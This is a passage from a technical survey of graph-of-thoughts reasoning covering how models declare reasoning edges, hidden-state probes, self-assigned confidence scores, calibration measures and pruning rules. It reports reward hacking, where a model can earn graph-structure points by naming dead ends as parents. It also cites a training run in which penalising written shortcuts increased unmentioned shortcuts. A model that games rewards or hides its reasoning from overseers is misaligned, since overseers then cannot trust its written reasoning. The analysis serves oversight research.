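Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, train a model to write its reasoning as a graph in one continuous text. At run time the model receives only the question, and no outside program chooses the next operation. Each step has a number, a list of parent steps, some content and one of seven labels, such as "known", "aggregate" or "reflect".

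Liu and colleagues built the training examples from ordinary chains of thought written by a large model, Qwen3-Max-Preview. They discarded chains with wrong answers, then had a related model, Qwen3-Max, translate the rest into graphs and check that each step fitted its label and its parents. The edges are thus Qwen3-Max's interpretation of reasoning that another model had already finished. A smaller model trained on these examples learns to write plausible edges, which may or may not match how it reaches its own answers.

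A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely. A program checks the answer and also computes a graph score from the declared structure, without evaluating the content of the steps. It checks, for example, that an "aggregate" step has more than one parent and that a path leads from the given facts to the answer. It also measures how much of the text lies on such paths.

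A model could try to earn points with a tidy graph and a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues limit what the graph score can do. Let *a* be the share of correct answers in the group, *g* the graph score of one answer, and *ḡ* the average graph score among the answers that are correct, or among those that are wrong, whichever group this answer belongs to. The training signal *A* is then

- *A* = (1 − *a*) + max(0, *g* − *ḡ*) for a correct answer,
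- *A* = −*a* + min(0, *g* − *ḡ*) for a wrong one.

If two of eight answers are correct, *a* is 0.25. A correct answer then gets at least 0.75, and a wrong one gets at most −0.25, however good its graph.

On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 10% before any of this training and 40% after learning from the graph examples. Reinforcement learning with this safeguard then raised its score to 46.7%. Without the safeguard, the score instead fell to 32.5%, as one would expect if the model had learned to improve its graphs at the expense of its answers.

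Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the same problems with ordinary chains of thought in place of graphs, and it scored 31.5%, compared with 40% for the model trained on graphs. This is fairly good evidence that the graph format helps, but the translation may also have tidied up the reasoning, which could account for part of the gain.

The safeguard doesn't protect against false edges when the answer is correct. Suppose the model follows a dead end and then solves the problem another way. Its graph score falls if it leaves the dead end unconnected to the answer, but rises if it names the dead end as a parent of some later step. The reward therefore favours graphs in which every step appears to have contributed to the answer.

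### Graph structure inside ordinary reasoning

A model that writes a plain chain of thought may still represent branching dependencies internally. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these dependencies in hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose edges have a direction and never form a loop.) Their main test used logic problems with known proofs. For each statement in a proof, they gave the model the facts, the rules and that one statement, then trained linear functions called probes on the hidden states. The probes estimated how deep the statement lay in the proof, how far it was from other statements, and which ones it was directly linked to.

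In Qwen3-14B the probes worked best around layer 25. They did much worse when the model received the statement without the facts and rules, or when the probes were given only word counts. Zhong and colleagues also tracked the hidden states while the model wrote its reasoning. The match with the known proof improved steadily in runs that ended with the right answer and stayed fairly flat in runs that ended with a wrong one.

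To test whether this structure affects the answer, they altered the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, partway through its reasoning to move the probes' estimates closer to the known proof. They ran 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong three times each. The number of correct answers rose from 47 to 73 out of 363. On 121 problems that it had originally got right, the number hardly changed, going from 332 to 334.

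So the order of the written steps is a poor guide to whether the underlying computation is linear. The steering result is harder to interpret because the intervention uses the correct proof. It may strengthen a structure the model relies on, or it may give the model information about the solution, and a comparison with unsteered runs can't distinguish the two. The probes also recover the structure of the problem's proof, which isn't a record of the steps the model used. Training them requires problems with known graphs, and nobody has such a graph for a merged contract.

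### What an overseer can learn from an edge

Suppose a company merges four contracts and later finds that one of them contained a forged clause. It now has to work out which thoughts the forgery could have affected, and how much the graph's edges help depends on what created them. If the program made separate calls and stored its prompts, the company can identify as suspect any thought whose prompt contained the forged contract or text derived from it. The other thoughts are clear, apart from any influence the forgery had on scoring.

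| System | What draws the edge | What the edge establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of thoughts with a fixed plan | The program | The parent was in the prompt |
| Framework of Thoughts | The program | The parent was available to the operation |
| Reinforced Graph of Thoughts | The program, from the controller's plan | The parent was an input to the operation |
| Learn to Think | The program | The parent was in the prompt |
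| Adaptive Graph of Thoughts | The model, between calls | The model linked the two thoughts |
| Diagram of Thought | The model, within one reply | The parent exists and the record has the right form |
| Graph Reasoning Paradigm | The model, within one reply | The model named this parent |
| Probing of hidden states | A probe | The hidden states contain information about this link |

Even when the program decides the edges, the model may have ignored a parent thought that it was given. But a missing edge does show that the model didn't use a thought's text, because that text wasn't in its prompt.

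Adaptive Graph of Thoughts (Pandey et al.) also makes separate calls, but it defines the step that answers a thought as a function of that thought and the whole current graph. The model can therefore receive earlier thoughts that have no edge to the new one. For tracing the forged clause, the stored prompts are more reliable than the edges, which are the model's annotations of those prompts.

In one continuous reply, all the earlier text remains available to the model, whichever parents it lists. A step that lists step 3 as its only parent may in fact depend on step 5, or on an assumption the model never wrote down. The forged clause could therefore have influenced every later step, even those with no edge connecting them to it. The validator in Diagram of Thought can't detect such unlisted dependencies, since it checks only that step 3 exists. Zhang and colleagues do allow some edges to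 carry a certificate that a solver has checked. The certificate can establish that one statement follows from another, but not how the model arrived at either.

An overseer who controls the text can test a declared edge by deleting the parent step and having the model continue from there. Such tests matter most when training has put pressure on the written reasoning, because the text can then change without a matching change in behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

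## How a model scores its own thoughts

When no program can check a thought, the evaluator *ℰ* has to get its score from the model that wrote it. The four main ways to do this can give very different scores for the same thought.

### Four ways to get a score

**Asking whether the thought is true.** The program shows the model a thought and offers two options, for example:

```
Task: sort the digits 3 7 0 2 7 1
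Result: 0 1 2 3 7 7
Is this result
(A) correct
(B) incorrect
Reply with one letter:
```

The program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token (a word or word fragment), rather than a written reply. If these are 0.72 and 0.24, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* uses this method and calls the score P(True). In its 2022 experiments, typical scores were close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination.

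In the same experiments, models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers, so a large model's own thoughts are relatively hard for it to judge. Judgements also improved when the prompt showed five of the model's answers to the question before asking about one of them, though less for code and long mathematical solutions. A graph can easily supply these other answers, because the evaluator *ℰ* receives the other candidates too.

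**Asking for a number.** Some commercial models return only text, without token probabilities. The program can then ask for a figure:

```
How likely is it that the result above is correct?
Give a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.
```

Models asked to rate their confidence tend to give numbers near the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) collected 15,000 such ratings from five Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, and 13,121 were 90 or higher. They also let the models choose between answering, for +1 point if right and −2 if wrong, and passing for 0. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so a model that was 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they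 had stated 90 or more.

The wording of the question also affects the scores. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the number with five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea", the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who rewords the scoring prompt may therefore keep different thoughts.

A program can score thoughts by measuring agreement between samples. This works like self-consistency, but the program keeps each answer's share of the vote as its score. If seven of ten samples give the same sorted list, that list scores 0.7. Ten samples allow at most eleven different scores, and each sample requires another call. With free text such as contracts, a model also has to group the samples that mean the same thing. If the model makes the same error in every sample, that error gets a perfect score.

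A developer with access to the model's internals can train a probe on its hidden states, like those used to look for proof structure, to predict whether an answer is right. In the simplest case the score is σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Once trained, the probe needs no extra model calls, but training it takes many answers already marked right or wrong.

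Timing also affects the quality of a score. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before solving a problem with the confidence they state afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, discrimination rose from 0.500, which is no better than chance, to 0.791. The difference was small for factual recall. Adaptive Graph of Thoughts relies on this kind of advance judgement when it has the model label a thought as simple or complex before answering it.

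### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

Suppose a model has scored ten thoughts, of which four are correct. The table also shows what happens if the program halves every score.

| Thought | Correct? | Score | Squared error | Halved score | Squared error, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.000 | 0.49 | 0.260 |
| 2 | yes | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.48 | 0.270 |
| 3 | no | 0.94 | 0.884 | 0.47 | 0.221 |
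| 4 | yes | 0.92 | 0.006 | 0.46 | 0.292 |
| 5 | no | 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.45 | 0.203 |
| 6 | yes | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.43 | 0.325 |
| 7 | no | 0.84 | 0.706 | 0.42 | 0.176 |
| 8 | no | 0.82 | 0.672 | 0.41 | 0.168 |
| 9 | no | 0.74 | 0.548 | 0.37 | 0.137 |
| 10 | no | 0.64 | 0.410 | 0.32 | 0.102 |

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) groups thoughts with similar scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct thoughts. With *N* thoughts in total and *n_b* in bin *b*,

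ECE = Σ_*b* (*n_b* / *N*) × |average score in *b* − share correct in *b*|.

With bins that are 0.2 wide, thoughts 1 to 8 fall into the top bin. Their average score is 0.9025 and half of them are correct, a gap of 0.4025. Thoughts 9 and 10 average 0.69 and neither is correct, a gap of 0.69. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.4025 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.46. Halving the scores keeps the same two groups but reduces their gaps to about 0.049 and 0.345, and the ECE falls to 0.11. The result depends on the bins. With a single bin for all ten thoughts, the halved scores would have an ECE of 0.03.

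The **Brier score** is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is a thought's score and *y* is 1 if the thought is correct and 0 if not. It doesn't use bins. The squared errors in the table add up to 4.06 for the original scores and 2.15 for the halved ones, so the Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.22. Lower is better for both measures.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or **AUROC**. It is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect thought in which the correct thought has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the correct thought scores higher in 21, so the AUROC is 0.875. Halving the scores changes none of these comparisons, so the AUROC stays the same.

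A scorer that gave every thought 0.4 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, both much better than the original scores. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so a program that used it to choose among candidates would do no better than picking at random.

### When a graph depends on calibration

A plan that keeps the best three thoughts keeps 1, 2 and 3 with either set of scores. A rule that accepts every thought scoring above 0.8 accepts eight with the original scores, four of them wrong, and none with the halved scores. A program that generates thoughts until one scores above 0.9 stops at thought 1 with the original scores, but continues until its budget runs out with the halved scores.

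Halving every score would also preserve comparisons between different kinds of node, but a model may in effect score each kind on a different scale. Suppose the sorted lists in a graph have scores like those in the third column and the merges have scores like those in the fifth. A program that always repairs the lowest-scoring thought would then repair many merges, including correct ones at 0.49, before a wrong list at 0.64. Calibrated scores would avoid this, because 0.7 would mean the same chance of being right for a list as for a merge.

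Averaging scores can make the choice between branches depend on the scores' exact values, not just their order. Suppose one branch of a graph has two thoughts that score 0.9 and 0.3, and another has two that score 0.62 each. The second branch has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.60. Squaring every score keeps the individual thoughts in the same order but gives the first branch the higher average, 0.45 against 0.38.

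The scheme therefore relies on calibration when a program

- compares a score with a fixed number, as in acceptance and stopping rules,
- weighs a score against a cost, such as the price of another call,
- compares scores that come from different scorers or different kinds of node, or
- adds, averages or multiplies scores.

The 2023 sorting plan just ranks candidates for the same step using a single scorer, which requires only discrimination. A developer with some labeled examples can also adjust a threshold instead of the scores. For example, accepting thoughts above 0.4 on the halved scale selects the same eight as accepting those above 0.8 on the original scale.

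Good discrimination across questions may not help a model choose among answers to one question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a scorer that assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Its AUROC over a mixed set of questions could be high, since most correct answers come from the easy ones. But it can't rank five answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same score. Choosing among candidates requires discrimination *within* a question, which is measured using only pairs of right and wrong answers to that question. Most published AUROC figures pool all questions, so they are weak evidence of how well a scorer would choose among the candidates for one node.

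### Current measurements

In the clearest recent test, a frontier model's scores were useful for ranking but far too high as probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. Of the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, it settled nine, with proofs or counterexamples formalized in the proof checker Lean.

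| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The average stated chance was 0.617, and the actual success rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a stated chance of 0.5 for every conjecture would have given. The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 0.75 included four of the nine successes, a rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest. Starting with the highest-scored conjectures would therefore have been a better use of time, even though the scores were too high. Three of the nine conjectures scored above 0.8 succeeded, whereas their scores implied seven or eight successes.

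The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some mathematically linked. The model also estimated its chances before starting, which tends to give weaker scores than judging finished work. The experiment is more informative about choosing which subtasks to attempt than about scoring completed thoughts.

In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to what happens at a single node. They had 13 models write two solutions to each problem, pick the better one and state their confidence in the choice. Three other models voted on which solution was better. Over 17,420 choices, the average confidence was only 0.005 higher when a model agreed with the vote than when it disagreed. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, confidence was higher when the model disagreed.

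The choices were not much better than the confidence figures. The eleven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters agreed with the judges' vote between 50% and 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The labels may explain part of this. If both solutions are right, or both wrong, the vote records only a preference, and the three judges were unanimous in just 53% to 75% of cases. But when Woo and colleagues restricted the analysis to unanimous votes, the gap in confidence was still only 0.008, and 38% of the choices made with a confidence of at least 0.9 went against the judges. The two larger models tested were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

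Averages can also hide this kind of failure. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest ECE of the models Woo and colleagues compared, 0.199. About 54% of its confidence scores were near 0.5, and 44% were near 0.985, where it was wrong 42% of the time. Woo and colleagues group answers by topic instead of by confidence score, so the two clusters partly cancel out within each topic. They also report a Brier score of 0.049 for this model, which can't be the average squared error for individual answers, because the confident errors alone would contribute 0.44 × 0.42 × 0.985², or about 0.18.

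Which of the four methods works best depends on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues compared three of them on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right:

| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution measures how much the share of correct answers differs between groups with different scores. The Brier score roughly equals a constant set by the overall share of correct answers, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus the resolution. Agreement among samples has the worst ECE in the table but the best Brier score, because its resolution is twice that of stated confidence. Stated confidence looks well calibrated because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the average success rate and rarely rose above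 0.5.

Without such a correction, stated numbers are usually much less well calibrated. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, confidence expressed in words, and stated numbers. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages, so a threshold that works for English contracts may fail for those in another language.

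### Training models to state better scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so it doesn't directly train a model to state accurate confidence, but fine-tuning can. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each training question ten times and used the percentage of correct answers as its target confidence. They then trained the model only on the confidence figure, not on the reasoning or the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the GSM8K math problems, the ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81.

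The improvement carried over only partly to harder problems. On MATH-500, which the model hadn't seen in this training, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63, and accuracy rose from 41% to 57%. The trained model wrote longer solutions when its confidence was low and rechecked its work more often, although none of its training examples demonstrated this.

In this training, all ten answers to a question received the same target, including the wrong ones, so the model learned how likely it was to solve the question, not which of its attempts had succeeded. That estimate is useful for deciding whether a node needs more work, but it may do little to help choose between candidates.

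Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use a model's hidden states to set the target for its stated confidence. They first trained a probe to read the hidden state between the chain of thought and the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. On four sets of factual questions and two models, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence. They then had the model write 20 answers per training question, scored each with the probe, and replaced the stated confidence in the text with the probe's score. In one example, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe's score was 66, so 66 replaced 85 in the text.

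After fine-tuning on such texts, the model stated the better-calibrated figure itself and no longer needed the probe. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia questions of the kind used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets. The average AUROC on those three sets rose from 0.715 to 0.783. A correction of the original numbers, fitted to the trivia questions, achieved a lower ECE on trivia (0.013) but a higher one on the other sets (0.274). Because it preserved the order of the numbers, it couldn't improve the ranking.

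The probe was much weaker at choosing between answers to the same question. Its within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, and picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe indicates which questions the model can answer, and recommend using it to estimate confidence rather than to select answers. In a graph of thoughts, it would suit a rule that accepts thoughts scoring above 0.8 better than one that keeps the best of five. In the experiment with open conjectures, by contrast, only the ranking was useful.

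Confident misconceptions also remained after the training. In a multiple-choice test, some questions got the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and every source of confidence scored these answers between 0.65 and 0.89. The tests covered factual questions with short answers. The probe's ranking transferred to MATH-500, but its probabilities did not.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how much its own samples agree. The planned version failed, and the training worked only after a later modification.

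### Getting confidence from a graph

The methods described so far score one thought or one answer at a time. A graph can also show how many lines of reasoning lead to an answer and where they meet. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) sample several independent chains of thought for a question and turn each step into a node. A helper model links steps that mean the same thing in different chains, and chains with the same final answer share an answer node.

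Suppose three chains try to sort a list. The first two start with the same tally of digits, continue differently and arrive at list A, while the third uses another tally and arrives at list B. A vote gives A a confidence of 2/3. Path weighting, the best of the three graph methods on most of the tests, merges the two matching tallies into one node with weight 2 and gives every other node weight 1. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results for each answer. A's two paths score 2 each and B's one path scores 1, so the confidence in A is 4/5. A second method counts the paths to each answer without multiplying weights. A third uses Katz centrality, which also counts indirect connections to an answer but gives distant ones less weight.

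On the MATH500 problems, path weighting had an AUROC of 0.815 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.609 for P(True) and 0.616 for stated confidence. The fairest comparison is with self-consistency, which also samples several chains and reached 0.753. Sampling and voting therefore account for about 70% of the gain over P(True), and the graph accounts for the rest. Path weighting also had a lower ECE than self-consistency (0.155 compared with 0.216), but its scores were still far from calibrated.

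The scores were nevertheless good enough for deciding which answers needed more work. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest-scoring answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They either asked the same model to look for flaws and revise its answer, or passed the question to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No change | Revise lowest 15% | Revise all | Pass on lowest 15% | Pass on all |
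|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.8 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 47.3 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 63.5 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 70.4 |

Handing off the lowest-scoring 15% of answers achieved between 52% and 62% of the improvement from handing off all of them, compared with about 15% expected from a random selection of the same size. Revising every answer worked less well than revising only the doubtful ones, which suggests that the model spoiled some correct answers. Zhang and colleagues write that revising everything lowered accuracy on MATH500, but in their figures it rose from 49.8% to 53.0%. Neither procedure depends on calibration, because both select a fixed share of answers by rank. A rule such as "revise anything below 0.5" would depend on it.

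These scores rely on the chains being independent, and in a graph of thoughts they usually aren't. In the sorting plan, all ten attempts at a merge start from the same two sorted halves. If one half is missing a digit, all ten merges may agree on a list without it, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake. To check the halves, the program would have to repeat the whole plan from the original list.

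A graph can also carry confidence forward from one step to the next. *Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a knowledge graph, a database whose nodes are things and whose edges are facts about them, instead of a graph of thoughts. Each piece of evidence is a path through the database. If a path leads to *n* candidate answers and *c* of them are correct, its confidence is (*c* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1). The added constants keep small samples from producing scores of 0 or 1. If the question is who Snoopy's brother is, the path "sibling of Snoopy" leads to Spike and Belle, so its confidence is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Adding the condition "male" leaves only Spike and raises the confidence to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

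This formula requires the correct answers, so Lu and colleagues trained a small helper model to propose paths for new questions and estimate each path's confidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo then received the paths with their scores, gave an answer, and stated its confidence in it. On WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in a database, the ECE was 3.1%. When they removed the scores but kept the paths, the ECE rose to 21.2%, while the quality of the answers hardly changed. On CWQ, a set of more complex questions, the ECE was about 18% even with the scores.

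A graph-of-thoughts program could likewise include each parent thought's score in the merge prompt to flag doubtful inputs. The benefit would depend on the source of those scores. The helper in this experiment learned from questions with known answers, but if an overconfident model scored its own parent thoughts, the merge would rely on inflated scores.

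## How scores prune the graph

A score changes the final answer only through the rule that decides which thoughts to drop. Suppose the model writes five sorted versions of a list, and the scorer gives them 0.62, 0.91, 0.55, 0.94 and 0.71, in the order written. Four common rules treat these scores differently:

- **Keep the best few.** The program ranks all five and keeps a fixed number. If that number is one, it keeps the fourth version. This rule always keeps something, even when every candidate is wrong.
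- **Beam search.** The program holds *k* partial solutions, requests *n* continuations of each, scores all *nk* and keeps the best *k*. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 5, it drops eight of ten at every step. A correct partial solution that scores badly early on never gets another chance.
- **Fixed threshold.** The program keeps every thought above a set score. A threshold of 0.7 keeps three versions. A threshold of 0.95 keeps none, so the plan also has to specify what happens then.
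- **Early stopping.** The program scores each version as soon as it arrives and stops asking once one passes. With a threshold of 0.9 it stops after the second version, which saves three calls but means that the model never writes the fourth.

### Stopping early to save calls

*DGoT* (Dynamic Graph of Thoughts; Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used early stopping to reduce the computation needed to write abstracts for biomedical papers. Its graph had three stages (generate, merge and improve), with up to three attempts at each. The program couldn't use the real abstract at run time, so it scored each draft by its word overlap with the paper's introduction.

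The threshold for each stage was the average score at that stage when the full plan was first run on training papers. On a new paper, the program moved on as soon as a draft passed the threshold, and it skipped the merge if it had only one draft.

Over 5,224 test papers, the fixed graph cost an average of 15.5 cents per paper at GPT-3.5 prices and the dynamic one 8.3 cents. Overlap with the real abstract was about the same, at 0.354 for the fixed graph and 0.358 for the dynamic one. A single chain of thought cost 1.7 cents and scored 0.314. Setting the thresholds adds to the cost of the dynamic graph, because each training paper goes through the full plan, which costs about as much as the dynamic graph saves on two later papers.

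Ning and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. They recorded the best of the three scores at each stage and fitted a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for maximum values. They set the threshold at μ − β ln(−ln *p*), where μ and β are the parameters of the fitted distribution, so that the best of three attempts stays below it with probability *p*. On 100 papers, moving from the simple average to *p* = 0.75 raised the cost from 8.4 to 11.9 cents. The score available to the program rose from 0.303 to 0.317, but overlap with the real abstract rose only from 0.313 to 0.314.

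A stopping rule may also end a run for a trivial reason. In *GraphEvoResearcher* (2026), all 150 runs of a reasoning graph stopped at depth 2, although the limit was 4. The rule ended a run once the model had given any answer at depth 2 or beyond, and the prompt made the model state its conclusion in the first step. The runs therefore don't show whether the branches had converged. The released software includes a rule that stops a run when the graph's score levels off, but none of the headline results used it.

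### Eight parts and two scorers

A small calculation shows how much the scorer matters when an output has several parts. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, *t* the share of correct ones that the scorer accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Among accepted thoughts, the share that are correct is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and the output has eight parts that must all be correct. The program requests candidates for each part until the scorer accepts one, then merges the eight accepted candidates.

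| Scorer | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Accepted thoughts that are correct | All eight right | Average attempts per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.4% | 1 |
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 90% | 43% | 2 |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 61% | 2% | 1.3 |

The lenient scorer accepts more of the correct thoughts, but the chance of getting all eight parts right is about twenty times lower. Accepting a thought multiplies the odds that it is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 9 for the strict scorer and about 1.6 for the lenient one. It is therefore more useful to reduce the share of wrong thoughts that get through. For the strict scorer, accepting all correct thoughts instead of 90% would raise the chance of eight right parts from 43% to 47%, while accepting 5% of wrong thoughts instead of 10% would raise it to 65%.

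The figures also depend on the share of candidates that are correct. If only 20% are correct, 69% of the thoughts that pass the strict scorer are correct, and all eight parts are correct about 5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the merge never fails, that every part is equally hard, and that errors are independent. Independence is the least realistic assumption, and the effect of dropping it depends on which errors are correlated.

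If the model always succeeds at half of the parts and always fails at the rest, half of all candidates are still correct on average, but a program that retries each part until a candidate passes will eventually accept a wrong version of every part the model can't do. The chance of getting all eight parts right falls back to 0.4%, the same as with no scorer. Limiting the number of attempts would help. The strict scorer rejects three wrong versions in a row 73% of the time, but three correct ones only 0.1% of the time, so three rejections are a good reason to send the part to a person.

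Correlation between errors in different parts can help the user. If each of eight accepted parts has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is between 20% and 90%. It is 20% if no two errors ever occur in the same output, and 90% if the parts always fail together, for example because the model misread one shared instruction.

A program might also check each thought twice and require both checks to pass, as Lei and colleagues require several approvals for a step. Two independent strict checks would accept 81% of correct thoughts and 1% of wrong ones, raising the chance that all eight parts are right to 91%. If the second check repeats every mistake of the first, the chance stays at 43%. Shared mistakes are likely when the same model writes and scores the thoughts. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, models were better at judging a smaller model's answers than their own.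 A developer should therefore measure *f* on the model's own wrong answers, because errors written by people or other models may be easier to catch.

### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the highest score tends to pick a candidate that the scorer has overrated. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85.

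With *n* equally good candidates and scoring noise of standard deviation σ, the top score is too high by *m_n*σ on average. For normally distributed noise, *m_n* is about 1.16 for five candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. If the candidates also differ in quality, with standard deviation *s*, only a fraction *s*² / (*s*² + σ²) of the top scorer's lead over the average reflects better quality. Suppose the average quality is 0.6, and *s* and σ are both 0.1. The top scorer of five would have an average score of 0.76 and an average quality of 0.68. With twenty candidates, the figures would be 0.86 and 0.73. Adding candidates still helps in this model, but half of the apparent gain is noise.

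This also distorts comparisons between nodes in a graph, because a merge with ten attempts will tend to have a higher winning score than a sort with five, even if both are equally reliable.

Ning and colleagues' data contain an example with real text. On 100 papers, they raised the number of attempts per stage from 3 to 15, using InternLM2. The winning draft's overlap with the introduction, which was the score used for selection, rose from 0.448 to 0.530. Its overlap with the real abstract barely changed, from 0.481 to 0.478, while the cost rose from 6.4 to 32.3 cents. Noise is only part of the explanation, because an abstract serves a different purpose from an introduction, and a draft can resemble one without resembling the other. In a related test with shorter prompts, ChatGLM2's overlap with the real abstract was slightly lower with a graph (0.382) than with a single chain of thought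 (0.401), but its selection score was much higher with the graph (0.475 against 0.305).

Generating more candidates can make the answer worse if a flaw in the scorer gives high scores to a few wrong ones. Suppose 5% of candidates are wrong but always earn the top score. At least one of these appears 23% of the time among five candidates and 92% of the time among fifty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes this decline for best-of-*N* sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of *N* responses, and proposes pessimistic scoring as a remedy.

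A score may also rise over many rounds because the scorer has become more lenient. Selection inflates the winner's score even if the scorer never changes. A developer can tell these effects apart by having the scorer rate a fixed set of old thoughts in early and late rounds, and by evaluating each winner again. If the old thoughts' scores rise, the scorer has drifted. If those scores don't change but the winner's score falls when it is evaluated again, selection had inflated it. The second evaluation has to differ from the first, for example by using new test items or another scorer, because repeating the same prompt and reading the same token probabilities would return the same number.

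*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures how much programs overestimate their progress when they repeatedly revise something and keep the revisions that score well. It found overestimates in loops with Qwen models and in two prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. Checking for them meant scoring the starting version and the version after 19 rounds on 64 items never used for selection, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search's nominal budget. Calibrated acceptance thresholds, intended to prevent the problem, improved single decisions on fresh evaluations, mainly by accepting fewer revisions, but they did not improve complete runs that kept reusing the same items.

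The size of the correction depends on how similar the candidates are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studies this for developers who try *N* prompts on a test set and report the winner's score. In the simple noise model, if the scoring errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At ρ = 0.75 it is half as large. Ten merges of the same two lists may well have errors this similar, and a correction that treated them as independent would then be too big. However, the error they share stays in all ten scores.

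### How accurate a scorer must be for tree search

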